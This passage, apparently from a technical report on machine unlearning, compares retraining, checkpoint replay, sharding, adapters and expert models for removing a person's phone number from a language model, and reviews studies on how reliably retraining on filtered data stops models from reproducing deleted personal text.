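If the woman's number had been in the weights that Apertus 1.5 started from, further training on cleaner text might have gradually erased it. Relying on further training is the simplest way to avoid a full run, and it needs no preparation. A developer who plans ahead can instead restart from a checkpoint, divide the data among several models, or keep private data in removable parts of the model.

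### Training further and relying on forgetting

Each training step partly undoes the adjustments that earlier steps made to the weights. The effect of text that doesn't come up again therefore tends to fade, which researchers call forgetting. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues measured how fast this happens. They trained a language model with 110 million weights on web text and, at one step, inserted a batch of 4,096 sequences of random tokens, some of them repeated up to 100 times. After that, they trained it only on ordinary text.

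The researchers then compared each planted sequence with other random sequences they could have planted instead, and ranked them all by the model's loss. The rank gives a score called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying the candidates in order of loss. A sequence the model was never trained on has an exposure of about 1. The planted sequences reached about 2 and fell back to 1 within 10,000 steps.

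That is a weak test for a memorised phone number. An exposure of 2 only places a sequence a quarter of the way down the ranking, whereas the woman's number would score 33 if the model ranked it first among all ten billion ten-digit numbers. The same researchers also tested a harder case, a speech-recognition model in which examples repeated 20 times reached an exposure of 14. Their exposure fell to 5.6 after 10,000 training steps without them and to about 2 after another 40,000, still slightly above the level for unseen examples.

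Newer evidence from language models supports this. For *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues trained six models with the test passages inserted at different phases of pretraining, and found that models can forget sensitive text that stops appearing in training. They advise developers to put such text early, so that plenty of other training text follows it.

It is hard to say how long a developer must wait for a model to forget an example. Jagielski and colleagues found that models forget repeated and unusual examples more slowly. An image model remembered examples seen just before a tenfold cut in step size for longer than those seen just after it, because the smaller steps did less to overwrite them. A developer who continues training with the small steps typical of the end of a run may therefore have to wait longer.

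The cost can be nothing if an update is already planned. Otherwise, 10,000 steps of 4 million tokens each on a 70-billion-weight model would cost about $29,000 at the speed and price assumed for Apertus. But the experiments don't show that 10,000 steps would be enough for a model more than 600 times the size of the one tested. The model's quality shouldn't fall if the new text is as varied as the old, but training on narrow text does damage it. When Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, trained a 7-billion-weight model further on code alone, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 57 to 30 per cent.

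The bigger weakness is that the developer never knows when the text is gone. Jagielski and colleagues say that their attacks cannot prove that a model has forgotten an example, and email addresses that seem forgotten can become extractable again. In one small image experiment, an attacker who knew the full dataset and the order of the batches could repeat the training with and without a given example and compare the results. After 95 more passes through the data, the attacker could still tell with 97 per cent accuracy whether the model had trained on that example. Few real attackers know that much, but the example had clearly left a trace in the weights.

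### Restarting from a checkpoint

A checkpoint saved before training reached the first of the woman's four pages was not influenced by any of them. If the developer deletes all four pages from the training data, loads this checkpoint and runs the rest of the training again, the new model will not be influenced by them either. To do this, the developer must have kept checkpoints and a record of which pages were used in each step. Each checkpoint must also include the optimiser state, a set of running averages that the training program uses to scale its changes to each weight.

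In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) set the stricter goal of reproducing, bit for bit, the model that the same run would have produced if the deleted records had contributed nothing to the loss. The training program logged which records were in each small batch, along with the random seed, the step size and the points at which it updated the weights. The replay used a copy of the data without the deleted records. It kept each batch's place and shape, and put a dummy with zero weight in the loss where each deleted record had been.

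For comparison, a separate run started from the same checkpoint with the original data and gave the deleted records zero weight. In the largest test, on the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, every weight in the two models matched, and so did the optimiser state. The method also worked on a 1-billion-weight Llama model after 400 of its 4,000 fine-tuning examples were deleted.

Replay saved almost no time in the Pythia test, which deleted a random 5 per cent of 20,256 records. The first deleted record came up at the second step, so the replay had to begin at the start of the run and took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original. Less of the run has to be repeated when the deleted records appear late in it. In a smaller Pythia model, removing 203 records from near the end meant repeating 41 per cent of the steps.

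The expected cost follows from a simple argument. Suppose a text occurs $m$ times, at random points in a single pass through the data. The occurrences cut the run into $m+1$ stretches, and by symmetry these have the same average length. The developer can keep only the first stretch, before the earliest occurrence, so the share of the run to repeat is on average

$$1 - \frac{1}{m+1} = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

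On average, the developer repeats 50 per cent of the training for one occurrence, 80 per cent for the woman's four pages and 95 per cent for twenty occurrences. These figures also hold only if there is a checkpoint immediately before the first occurrence. If checkpoints are further apart, the developer has to go back further. If training makes five passes through the data, even a record with one copy first appears in the first fifth of the run, so the developer repeats 90 per cent on average.

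At Apertus prices, removing the four pages would cost about $8.8 million instead of $11 million, not counting the cost of repeating the later stages of training. Checkpoints save the least on duplicated text, which is also the most likely to leak. Removing ten scattered copies, for example, means repeating 91 per cent of the run. Deduplication before training helps a little. It reduces the woman's pages from four to three and the expected replay to 75 per cent.

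Batching requests, like duplication, means restarting earlier in training. A hundred requests for one page each require repeating 99 per cent of the run, so the developer can save money by batching requests or by restarting late, but hardly by both. Putting all the text that people might want removed into the last 5 per cent of training would limit the replay to that 5 per cent, at a cost of about $550,000. But Wei and colleagues advise the opposite, because the newest text has had the least time to fade from the model.

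A partial rerun can remove a text without a bit-for-bit match. An ordinary restart from a clean checkpoint also leaves the text out, and should give a model of about the same quality. The detailed log adds a way for someone else to check the procedure, but the match is still only with one particular run. When Abdullah X packed the remaining records into new, full batches, the same data produced different weights.

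The log took about 4 megabytes in the largest test, while a single checkpoint took 11 gigabytes. All the tests ran on one chip and continued training finished models. Training on thousands of chips adds details that a replay would have to reproduce, such as the order in which the chips combine their results. Each test also handled only one deletion. After a real deletion, the developer would also have to delete the old run's later checkpoints, because they derive from the removed text.

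### Splitting the data among separate models

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer divides the data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models never exchange updates, so a record affects only the model for its own shard, and removing the record requires retraining only that model. To answer a query, the system runs all the models and combines their outputs, for instance by majority vote.

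For example, a hospital with a million patient notes might split them into 20 shards of 50,000 and train a separate model on each. To delete one note, it would retrain only that shard's model on the remaining 49,999 notes, which is about a twentieth of the full job.

Slicing saves a little more. Suppose each shard has four slices. The developer trains the model on slice 1 and saves a checkpoint, continues on slices 1 and 2 and saves another, and goes on until the model has trained on all four together. Counted in slices, the stages cost 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 10 in total. A note in slice 3 cannot have affected the first two stages, so removing it costs 7. The average over all four slices is 7.5, or 75 per cent of the shard's training. With $R$ slices, the average share is

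$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$$

so even a great many slices save at most a third. With 20 shards of four slices, removing one note takes 3.75 per cent of the full job, and the hospital has to store 80 checkpoints.

Scattered copies are a problem here too, though a smaller one. If $K$ records fall at random among $S$ shards, each shard has none of them with probability $(1-1/S)^K$, so the expected share of the models to retrain is $1-(1-1/S)^K$, ignoring slices.

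| Scattered records to remove | Share repeated from a checkpoint | Share repeated with 20 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 80% | 19% |
| 10 | 91% | 40% |
| 20 | 95% | 64% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% |

Removing the woman's four pages would mean repeating 19 per cent of the Apertus run, which would cost about $2 million. The hospital can avoid retraining several shards by putting all of one patient's notes in the same shard. To do the same, a developer working from a web scrape would have to recognise before training that a choir newsletter and a forum thread mention the same person.

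Sharding saves little if requests are frequent. Handling 1,200 single-page requests one at a time, at $550,000 each, would cost $660 million a year. Handling them in monthly batches of 100 would affect nearly every shard and cost about $131 million a year, compared with $132 million for retraining a model without shards every month. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the advantage of sharding disappears once a batch contains more than about three requests per shard.

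Quality can suffer because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards of 50 slices each on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. On shopping records, handling eight removal requests was 4.6 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand categories, handling 39 requests was only 1.4 times faster. Top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's first five guesses, fell by 19 points. The loss was much smaller when every shard's model started from the same pretrained model. On a smaller image task with ten shards, top-five accuracy then fell by less than 1 point.

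For a language model, the computation and storage needed after training may matter more. Twenty 70-billion-weight models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, take about as much training computation as one model trained on all of it. But every answer then takes 20 times the computation, and the weights take 20 times the storage. Smaller models would reduce both but lower quality. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning research, notes that more shards reduce the retraining needed for each removal but leave more models to train and maintain, which limits the design as models and datasets grow.

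In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a fresh copy of one pretrained model on each user's data, combine the resulting weight changes and store only the merged model. To remove a user, they repeat that user's fine-tuning with the same random seeds and subtract the resulting weight change. Removing 500 Twitter users one after another took 250 times less computation than retraining after each request.

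Simply averaging so many models lowers accuracy, though. To restore it, the researchers keep a mask for each user that selects the weights relevant to that user. Each mask takes up 1/32 as much space as the full model, so 500 masks take up about as much as 16 models. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion weights.

### Keeping private data in removable parts

If only one part of a model has learned from a private dataset, the developer can take that part out and keep the rest. Adapters are the best-known parts of this kind. They are small sets of extra weights that the developer trains while the pretrained weights stay fixed. For a layer with a $d \times d$ table of pretrained weights $\overline{W}$, the usual adapter consists of two thin tables $X$ and $Y$, each $r \times d$:

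$$W = \overline{W} + X^{\top}Y$$

With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, the adapter adds about 131,000 weights to the layer's 16.8 million. Setting $X$ or $Y$ to zero restores the original layer.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes S3T, a system that uses adapters. S3T divides the fine-tuning data into slices and trains the top layer's adapter on slice 1. It then freezes that adapter, trains the next layer's adapter on slices 1 and 2, and continues down the layers. A record in slice 3 can affect only the adapters trained from the third stage onwards, so the developer can remove its influence by switching those adapters off, without retraining.

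A request that affects slice 1 would force the developer to switch off every adapter. To prevent this, the developer trains several versions in advance with the slices in different orders, such as 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. If a request affects slice 1, the developer can still use slices 2, 3 and 4 in the last version. If another request then affects slice 2, the developer can switch to 3-4-1-2 and use slices 3 and 4. Once no version has a usable slice left, the developer has to train again.

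The preparation therefore takes several fine-tuning runs instead of one, and most removals after that take almost no computation. Before any removal, the adapters work about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. A 7-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 43.6 per cent on a general knowledge test, against 43.3 with ordinary fine-tuning, but did worse on a truthfulness test, scoring 43.0 against 46.3. Each removal can discard much more than the record itself, because the model loses everything it learned from at least one slice. In a timing test on small images, handling 1,000 removal requests was 25 times as fast as fully retraining after each one, and 2.8 times as fast as SISA.

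Tuned prompts, which are smaller still, are learned numbers that the system adds to the model's input without changing its weights. *LMEraser* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) groups similar private images into clusters and trains a prompt and a small output layer for each cluster. The prompt is a frame of pixels around the image. A removal retrains only one cluster's prompt and output layer, which took between 12 and 214 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. In one test, accuracy fell from 73 to 70 per cent after half the private data was removed. All of these experiments were in image classification, so they are only indirect evidence for models that write text.

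*LMEraser* also assumes that nobody will ask for public data to be removed, and uses that data to train the fixed part of the model. S3T assumes that removal requests concern only fine-tuning data. Neither assumption holds for the woman, whose number is on four public web pages. If the underlying model learned her number in pretraining, removing an adapter or a prompt leaves it in place.

Shi and colleagues built removable parts into a language model at a larger scale. Their model, FlexOlmo, is a mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router that assigns each token to some of them. They first trained a 7-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens of public text, then trained seven more experts on 50 billion tokens each, including one on news, one on Reddit posts and one on academic papers. They kept the public model frozen while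 training these experts, so the news data could influence only the news expert and its entry in the router. Deleting both removes the news data's influence without further training.

Removing the news expert made FlexOlmo write worse news articles, but it did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. With all its experts, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, against 42.4 for the public model alone. A smaller version averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks, while an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together reached 51.5 with about twice the training computation. With equal computation and half the data, the ordinary model reached 46.3. The loss in quality compared with joint training is therefore modest, but the full FlexOlmo uses 20 billion weights for each token instead of 7 billion, so every answer takes more computation.

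This arrangement suits a publisher who withdraws a whole archive better than a person who wants one article removed. To delete a single article and keep the rest of the news data, the developer has to retrain the news expert, which costs about $6,000 by the $6ND$ formula. Removing the expert does not remove the text if the public data contains it too.

Data confined to an expert can still leak while the expert is in use. Shi and colleagues prompted models with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted how many documents the models closely reproduced. They extracted 1.6 per cent of the documents from a model trained on them in the ordinary way, 0.7 per cent from FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert, and 0.1 per cent from a model not trained on them. For sensitive data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy.

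Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, try to make single sequences removable. During pretraining, each repeated sequence has an identifier that switches on its own set of neurons, which stay off for other text. Much of the word-for-word detail collects in those neurons because other sequences don't overwrite it, and the developer can drop them after training. In models of up to 1.7 billion weights, dropping them removed the detail only partly, closing more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories. The models did as well on new text as ordinary ones. The developer also has to give copies of a sequence the same identifier, which is harder when a phone number appears on pages that are otherwise different.

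### Why a finished model can't use most of these designs

An ordinary model does not store the woman's number in a separate part, and adding an adapter or an expert now would not move it into one. Dividing the data into shards now would mean training every shard's model from the start, which costs about as much as full retraining. Kuo and colleagues write that exact removal works only if the developer trained the original model with the matching method and still has the data to be removed. Restarting from a checkpoint is a partial exception, since a developer may have kept suitable checkpoints for other reasons.

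Ghosal and colleagues tested whether they could isolate memorised text after training. They trained small models on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times each, then switched off the neurons that appeared most responsible for those stories. This also made the models worse at ordinary text. The damage was smaller when the memorised sequences were random tokens, apparently because natural stories rely on the same neurons as general language. A phone number resembles random tokens more than a paragraph of medical notes does, so it may be easier to remove without harming the model's handling of other text.

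A developer can still add adapters to a finished model to isolate data that arrives later, but small fine-tuning jobs are cheap enough to repeat in full. For the larger Apertus fine-tuning set, using 20 shards would cut the computing cost of one removal from $12,000 to about $600. Handling requests in monthly batches already lowers the cost to $120 per request without shards, so splitting the data makes sense only if people can't wait a month.

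## Does retraining on filtered data stop the model from producing the sequence?

Sharding, replay from a checkpoint and removable experts are all meant to match the model that full retraining on the filtered data would produce. If full retraining doesn't reliably stop a model from writing out a phone number, neither do these methods. Several groups have tested full retraining by removing text from a training set, training a new model on the rest and checking whether it still produces the removed text.

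### What deduplication and scrubbing achieve

The early tests concerned deduplication. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used C4, a web corpus in which one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times. They trained three models with 1.5 billion weights each: one on the original corpus, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. Each model then generated 100,000 texts with no prompt. For the model trained on one pass through the original corpus, 1.9 per cent of the generated tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from the training data. The share was 0.19 per cent with near-duplicates removed and 0.14 per cent with exact repeats removed. Neither kind of deduplication made the models worse at predicting new text. Because the models differed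 only in their training data, this is a cleaner comparison than the one Jang and colleagues made between OPT and GPT-Neo, model families from different developers.

Kandpal and colleagues found an even larger drop. They generated a million texts from the model trained on the original C4 and a million from the one trained on C4 with exact repeats removed, then counted the distinct 400-character passages that matched the training data. The first model produced 1.43 million such passages and the second produced 68,000, about a twentieth as many. But Lee and colleagues had trained both models, so this result is partly a remeasurement of theirs.

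Some repeated text survived the cleaning. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* examined the same models in 2022 and found that deduplication helped with sequences repeated up to about 100 times in the original corpus, but not with those repeated more often. This is probably because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text misses some copies. In *Mosaic Memory* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model on planted passages and changed four tokens in each copy. An attack that detects whether a passage was in the training data scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for identical copies, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Extracting a passage is harder than detecting it, but the result suggests that small differences between copies do little to prevent memorisation, and such differences can easily hide the copies from a deduplication program.

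A tenfold or twentyfold reduction across a corpus is a large gain for very little money, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that deduplication is not sufficient to protect bank passwords and medical records.

Scrubbing has a different limitation, because whether a string is sensitive often depends on where it appears. The woman advertises her phone number in the business directory, but the same number is a private detail in her choir's newsletter. A pattern for phone numbers matches both, and a rule that spares business listings keeps the number in the training data. Context also matters when the model produces the number. Lee and colleagues point out that even publicly available personal data can violate someone's expectations of privacy when it appears in a surprising context. Inspecting the training text can't show in advance which contexts a model will put the data in.

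Scrubbing all personal details isn't always possible, because some uses, such as healthcare, need them in the training data. Lukas and colleagues (2023), cited in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also found that models trained on scrubbed text still revealed some personal information, and revealed more when the models were larger and the text more repetitive.

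### Deleting memorised text and training again

Deduplication deliberately leaves one copy behind and scrubbing misses some text, so a fairer test of retraining would delete particular sequences that a model is known to reproduce. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, ran this test on models small enough to train repeatedly. Their main model had 1.6 billion weights and trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. One run took eight chip-days, which would cost about $480 at the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

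Researchers gave a trained model the first 25 tokens of every document in its training data and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. It did for 151,598 documents. They then removed those 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from random weights.

The result depends heavily on how closely text must match a sequence to be deleted. The mildest filter deleted only exact copies of all 50 tokens. Stricter filters slid a 50-token window along the training text and deleted the text inside it if it shared a shorter run of tokens with any listed sequence.

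| Shared run that triggers deletion | Share of training text deleted | Removed sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 0.05% | 40.1%, or about 60,700 |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0%, or about 12,100 |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6%, or about 3,900 |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1%, or about 1,650 |

With exact copies removed, the share was 48 per cent for the smallest model tested and 40 or 41 per cent for the larger ones. So a developer who deletes every exact copy and retrains from scratch may still end up with a model that produces two-fifths of the deleted text.

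A model can still produce a sequence after retraining on filtered data for two reasons. The first is that near-copies of the text remain in the data. Liu and colleagues picked a few of the surviving sequences at random and searched the training data for passages that differed from them by fewer than 20 tokens. They found such passages for every sequence they checked. One sequence was a quotation from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages quote with different capital letters or with "wherein" split into two words. Many others came from websites that fill the same template thousands of times, such as a genealogy site that prints one paragraph under every surname. Deleting the page for one surname leaves that paragraph on all the other pages, and the prompt supplies the missing name.

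The other reason is that some text is easy to predict. With the strictest filter, the sequences the retrained model still produced included the ten times table, the alphabet and a list of questions numbered (a), (b), (c). Liu and colleagues checked this by giving the same prompts to models trained on other data. The stricter the filter, the more often those models also completed the remaining sequences. Deleting pages can't prevent this kind of output, because it doesn't depend on any particular page.

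One surviving sequence, a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office, fits neither description very well. It isn't a pattern in the way a times table is, but a model can learn who followed Washington from many differently worded texts. A filter that looks for runs of words does not remove a fact that appears on many pages in different wording. This could also matter for private facts, such as a politician's illness.

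Liu and colleagues also tried to produce the effect deliberately. They took a text of about 250 tokens that the model could not have seen, made up to 2,000 damaged copies of it and fine-tuned models on those. In one version they replaced about half the tokens in each copy at random. Even a model with half a billion weights learned to complete the original word for word, although each copy contained only short fragments of it. The token-skipping used for Apertus may therefore fail when near-copies of a text have different gaps, because the model can learn from one copy what is missing in another. But the effect took hundreds of copies, and the woman's number is on four pages.

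Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the test with exact copies on OLMo-2-1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3 with about 1.5 billion weights. They retrained the model on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments within that one training run. For this one, they chose 1,000 sequences that an earlier version had memorised and replaced every exact copy with other text. The new model still completed 74.4 per cent of the sequences according to the main text, though the appendix says only "above 60%".

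Even the original model, which had seen all 1,000 sequences, completed fewer of them at other stages of training. The deletion may therefore account for only part of the missing quarter. A longer run on more text probably also contained more near-copies than Liu and colleagues' corpus.

### How much of this applies to a phone number?

Retraining on filtered data stops the model from producing a sequence less often than the headline figures suggest. Bordt and Pawelczyk note that many of the memorised documents they found were software licences or other boilerplate. The header of a common open-source licence appears in many files with different years in the copyright line, so deleting the 2013 version has almost no effect. But people are unlikely to ask for such text to be removed.

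Deleting every copy and then retraining does work for a string like a phone number, which can't be predicted from other text. If the prompt contains no clue, the retrained model can only guess. Its chance of getting all ten digits right is one in ten billion, or one in ten million if the prompt supplies the three-digit area code.

Retraining also reduced word-for-word completion in experiments on more ordinary text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned models on several datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. A 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, given the first half of each deleted news passage, completed 38 per cent of them word for word before retraining and 1.3 per cent after. For a model fine-tuned on invented patient records, the rate fell from 14 per cent to zero. News articles and medical notes are closer than licences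 to what people want removed, so these figures are probably a better guide than 40 or 74 per cent, though they come from small fine-tuning sets with far fewer stray copies of the deleted text than the web has.

A model retrained on filtered data can still produce the sequence if the prompt contains strong clues to it. Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion weights, on phone numbers from the models' training data. Given the 100 tokens before each number, the largest model completed 118 numbers, or 0.23 per cent. On average, the prompt already contained 85 per cent of each number the model got right and 18 per cent of each number it got wrong. Just before the numbers it got right, there was typically a fax number or neighbouring extension that differed by a digit or two. Models could complete personal details they had never trained on when the prompt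 gave away as much.

Suppose the directory page lists a fax number one digit away from the woman's phone number. Someone who prompts a retrained model with the fax number might get her phone number back, even though the filtered data doesn't contain it. That person could also have guessed her number without a model.

Email addresses are a more serious case, since many can be guessed from a name. When Luo and colleagues gave models a person's name and asked for the address, about 80 per cent of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, and most of them joined the first name to the last. Retraining without such an address can't stop a model from writing it. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated how much personal information models memorise. That is fair for addresses of this kind, but their tests covered only pretraining, not private data introduced through fine-tuning.

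Missed copies matter just as much for phone numbers. If the developer overlooks the forum thread, the new model trains on the woman's number again, though removing the other three pages still helps. Kandpal and colleagues found that models produced text with ten copies in the training data a thousand times as often as text with one, so output grew roughly with the cube of the number of copies. By that rule, going from four copies to one would cut output of the phone number by a factor of 64. This is only a rough guide, because they measured passages of 100 characters and the forum post spells half the digits as words.

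A stricter search for one number would flag much less text than the table suggests. The filter that looked for runs of five tokens deleted 31 per cent of the corpus because it was matching ordinary phrases from about 150,000 sequences. The woman's number, like any ten-digit string, contains six runs of five digits. If digits were random, about one such string in 2,800 would share a run with hers, or about 460 of the 1.28 million strings that Subramani and colleagues' detectors flagged in the Pile. Area codes would raise the number of matches, but a person could still look through them in a day or two. The search would even find the forum post if her friend left five digits in a row as digits.

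### Removing one person's address can expose another's

Borkar and colleagues studied how deleting some people's text affects whether a model produces other people's text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles into which they had inserted email addresses from Enron, each exactly once. Before fine-tuning, they made sure that the model did not already produce any of these addresses.

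The researchers looked for leaks by giving the fine-tuned model 25,000 ten-token prompts, taken at random from the web and unrelated to the addresses. The model continued each prompt for 256 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token, and a program searched the output for addresses from the training data. The researchers deleted every address they found from that data, fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again on what remained, and ran the same prompts.

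The retrained model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. The researchers deleted those too and retrained again. After four rounds, the prompts produced no further addresses, though Borkar and colleagues caution that other prompts or another way of choosing tokens might. Earlier work on image classifiers called this the onion effect, because removing one layer of memorised examples exposes the next.

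The retrained model again exposed new addresses when the researchers removed a tenth of all the addresses at random, rather than removing the ones that had leaked. Such a removal might happen if people opted out without knowing whether they were at risk.

Since training involves chance, some new addresses might have appeared even without a deletion. To check, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the full data and ran the same prompts. In all five comparisons, and for both kinds of deletion, the models retrained after a deletion produced more new addresses than the models retrained on the full data. The control is somewhat narrow because it seems to have kept the order of the data and the other settings fixed, leaving only small differences in the chips' arithmetic. Shuffling the data might have changed the leaked addresses more.

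The first model had already assigned the newly exposed addresses higher probability than addresses that never surfaced, which suggests that they were close to leaking before retraining. If a model always picks the most probable continuation, each prompt yields a single text, so removing one address may expose the next most probable one. In that case, a more persistent attacker might have extracted some of these addresses from the first model too, and retraining mostly revealed an existing risk rather than creating a new one.

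Adding data had a stronger effect than removing it. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on growing shares of the addresses, this time sampling from the 40 most probable tokens. A model trained on half the addresses produced 57 of them, and one trained on all of them produced 283. Addresses that had been in the data all along became easier to extract, in one comparison more than seven times as easy. A scheduled retraining run usually deletes what people have asked to have removed and also adds a newer web scrape, and the additions could well expose more people than the deletions protect.

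Addresses can also return during fine-tuning, without retraining from scratch. In a separate experiment, Borkar and colleagues saved the model after every tenth of its fine-tuning and tested each version. Some addresses that one version produced were missing from the next and came back later, when the model trained on text that overlapped with them, such as another address with the same first name. The tests also found 177 of the delayed cases mentioned earlier, in which an address first leaked well after the model had seen it. When the researchers deleted the overlapping text from the stretch of training just before each of these addresses appeared and repeated that stretch, all but ten stopped leaking.

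That experiment gives the clearest evidence of a cause. It also suggests why phone numbers may be less prone to the effect, since two people's numbers seldom have much in common beyond the area code, while email addresses share first names, last names and domains.

All of these experiments were fine-tuning runs on small datasets in which personal addresses were unusually dense, so deleting a tenth of the addresses changed the data a lot. Deleting the woman's four pages from 15 trillion tokens is a minute change by comparison, and a monthly batch of 100 pages is not much bigger. The ripple effect of retraining a large model for a single request is probably too small to notice, though the experiments don't measure it. Their results apply quite directly to the hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' notes and repeats the job whenever someone leaves.

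### Comparing the old model with the new one

Retraining produces a second model, trained on the same data minus the deleted text. Wu and colleagues found that someone with access to both models can learn more about that text than from the old model alone. Differences between the models' next-token predictions give clues about what was removed.

In the hospital simulation, the attacker knew a few details about a patient, such as a name and a date of birth. The attacker recovered 14 per cent of the deleted records exactly from the old model alone, none from the retrained model alone, and 21 per cent from both together. The combination also raised the share of news passages recovered, from 38 to 44 per cent for Llama 2 and from 10 to 22 per cent for the smaller Phi-1.5. Using both helped most when the old model had memorised the text only moderately, as sensibly trained models usually do.

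This is mainly a problem for open models, because their old weights remain available. For a model that runs only on the developer's computers, an attacker would need to have recorded the old model's token probabilities before the switch. Wu and colleagues tried two defences. Training the new model on unrelated extra text, up to ten times as much as they had deleted, barely helped. Adding enough noise during training weakened the attack, but the model lost most of what it had learned from fine-tuning.

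These were again fine-tuning runs. Both models started from the same pretrained weights and went through the same training, so nearly all the differences between them came from the deletion. A new pretraining run starts from different random weights and usually includes newer data, so the trace of four web pages would be much harder to find among the other differences. The risk is greatest for the small, cheap, frequent reruns that otherwise suit individual removals best, so a hospital that repeats its fine-tuning for each departing patient should not publish the successive versions.

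### What the guarantee covers

Let $D$ be the training data and $D_f$ the deleted records, as before. After full retraining, the chance that the new model answers a prompt $p$ with the sequence $s$ is

$$\Pr(s \mid p,\; D \setminus D_f)$$

Retraining guarantees only that the deleted records do not appear in this expression. If the new model writes out the woman's number, the number came from the remaining text, the prompt or chance. The probability can still be high, because $s$ may occur in a page that nobody listed or be predictable from a fax number in the prompt.

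The guarantee also requires that none of the remaining data was derived from the deleted pages. Developers often fine-tune a new model on answers that an older one generated. If the older model had memorised the number, one of those answers could contain it.

The search for copies is therefore at least as important as the training run. The developer also needs to test the new model, starting with the prompts that extracted the number from the old one. If the number appears again, the training data probably still contains a copy. Other prompts might work even if these fail, but the chance falls sharply with each copy removed.

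Unlearning research usually judges a method by how closely its result resembles a retrained model. Liu and colleagues also conclude that even a perfect match may complete some of the deleted text, because the retrained model may do so itself. A method that adjusts the old weights can make one phone number less probable than retraining would, but still leave other traces of the woman's pages in the model.

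## How does gradient-ascent unlearning work, and how much cheaper is it?

Jang and colleagues proposed changing the finished model instead of the corpus. The developer takes the text that the model should stop producing and uses gradient ascent to make the model less likely to produce it. They reported that this took about 3.5 million times less computation than retraining. Their calculation is roughly correct, and the ratio would be larger for today's models. But it leaves out most of the work, and the two methods don't produce the same result.

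### Training in reverse

Ordinary training lowers the loss on a piece of text, and gradient ascent raises it. For a sequence $x$ of $T$ tokens, Jang and colleagues keep the usual training loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$ and reverse only the direction of the step. Training subtracts a small multiple of the loss's gradient from the weights $\theta$, and unlearning adds it:

$$\text{training: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(x) \qquad\qquad \text{unlearning: } \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)$$

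In the earlier example, gradient ascent would raise the loss on the woman's number from about 0.1 back to about 23, the loss from random guessing. The developer would need the number and some of the text around it, but not the rest of the corpus.

Gradient ascent starts from the final weights, not the weights from the step that used the newsletter page, so reversing the sign doesn't undo the original training. It can make the number improbable without recovering the model that training without the page would have produced.

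### When does a sequence count as forgotten?

The loss keeps rising as long as gradient ascent continues, so the developer needs a stopping point. Jang and colleagues set one using two measures.

Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true text before each one. In the seven-token sequence "the choir meets every Tuesday at seven", the model has to predict six tokens, from "choir" to "seven". If its top choice is right for four of them, its memorisation accuracy is 67 per cent.

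Extraction likelihood measures what the model writes without that help. The tester cuts the sequence at some point, gives the model the first part and lets it write the rest, then counts how many runs of $n$ tokens in the output also occur in the true remainder. Given "the choir", the model might write "meets every Tuesday at eight". That output contains four runs of two tokens, and three of them match, so with $n = 2$ this cut scores 75 per cent. The extraction likelihood is the average over all the cuts:

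$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n}\mathrm{Overlap}_n\big(f_\theta(x_{<t}),\; x_{\ge t}\big)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the part before the cut, $f_\theta(x_{<t})$ is the model's continuation of it, $x_{\ge t}$ is the true remainder, and $\mathrm{Overlap}_n$ is the share of matching runs. The experiments used $n = 10$.

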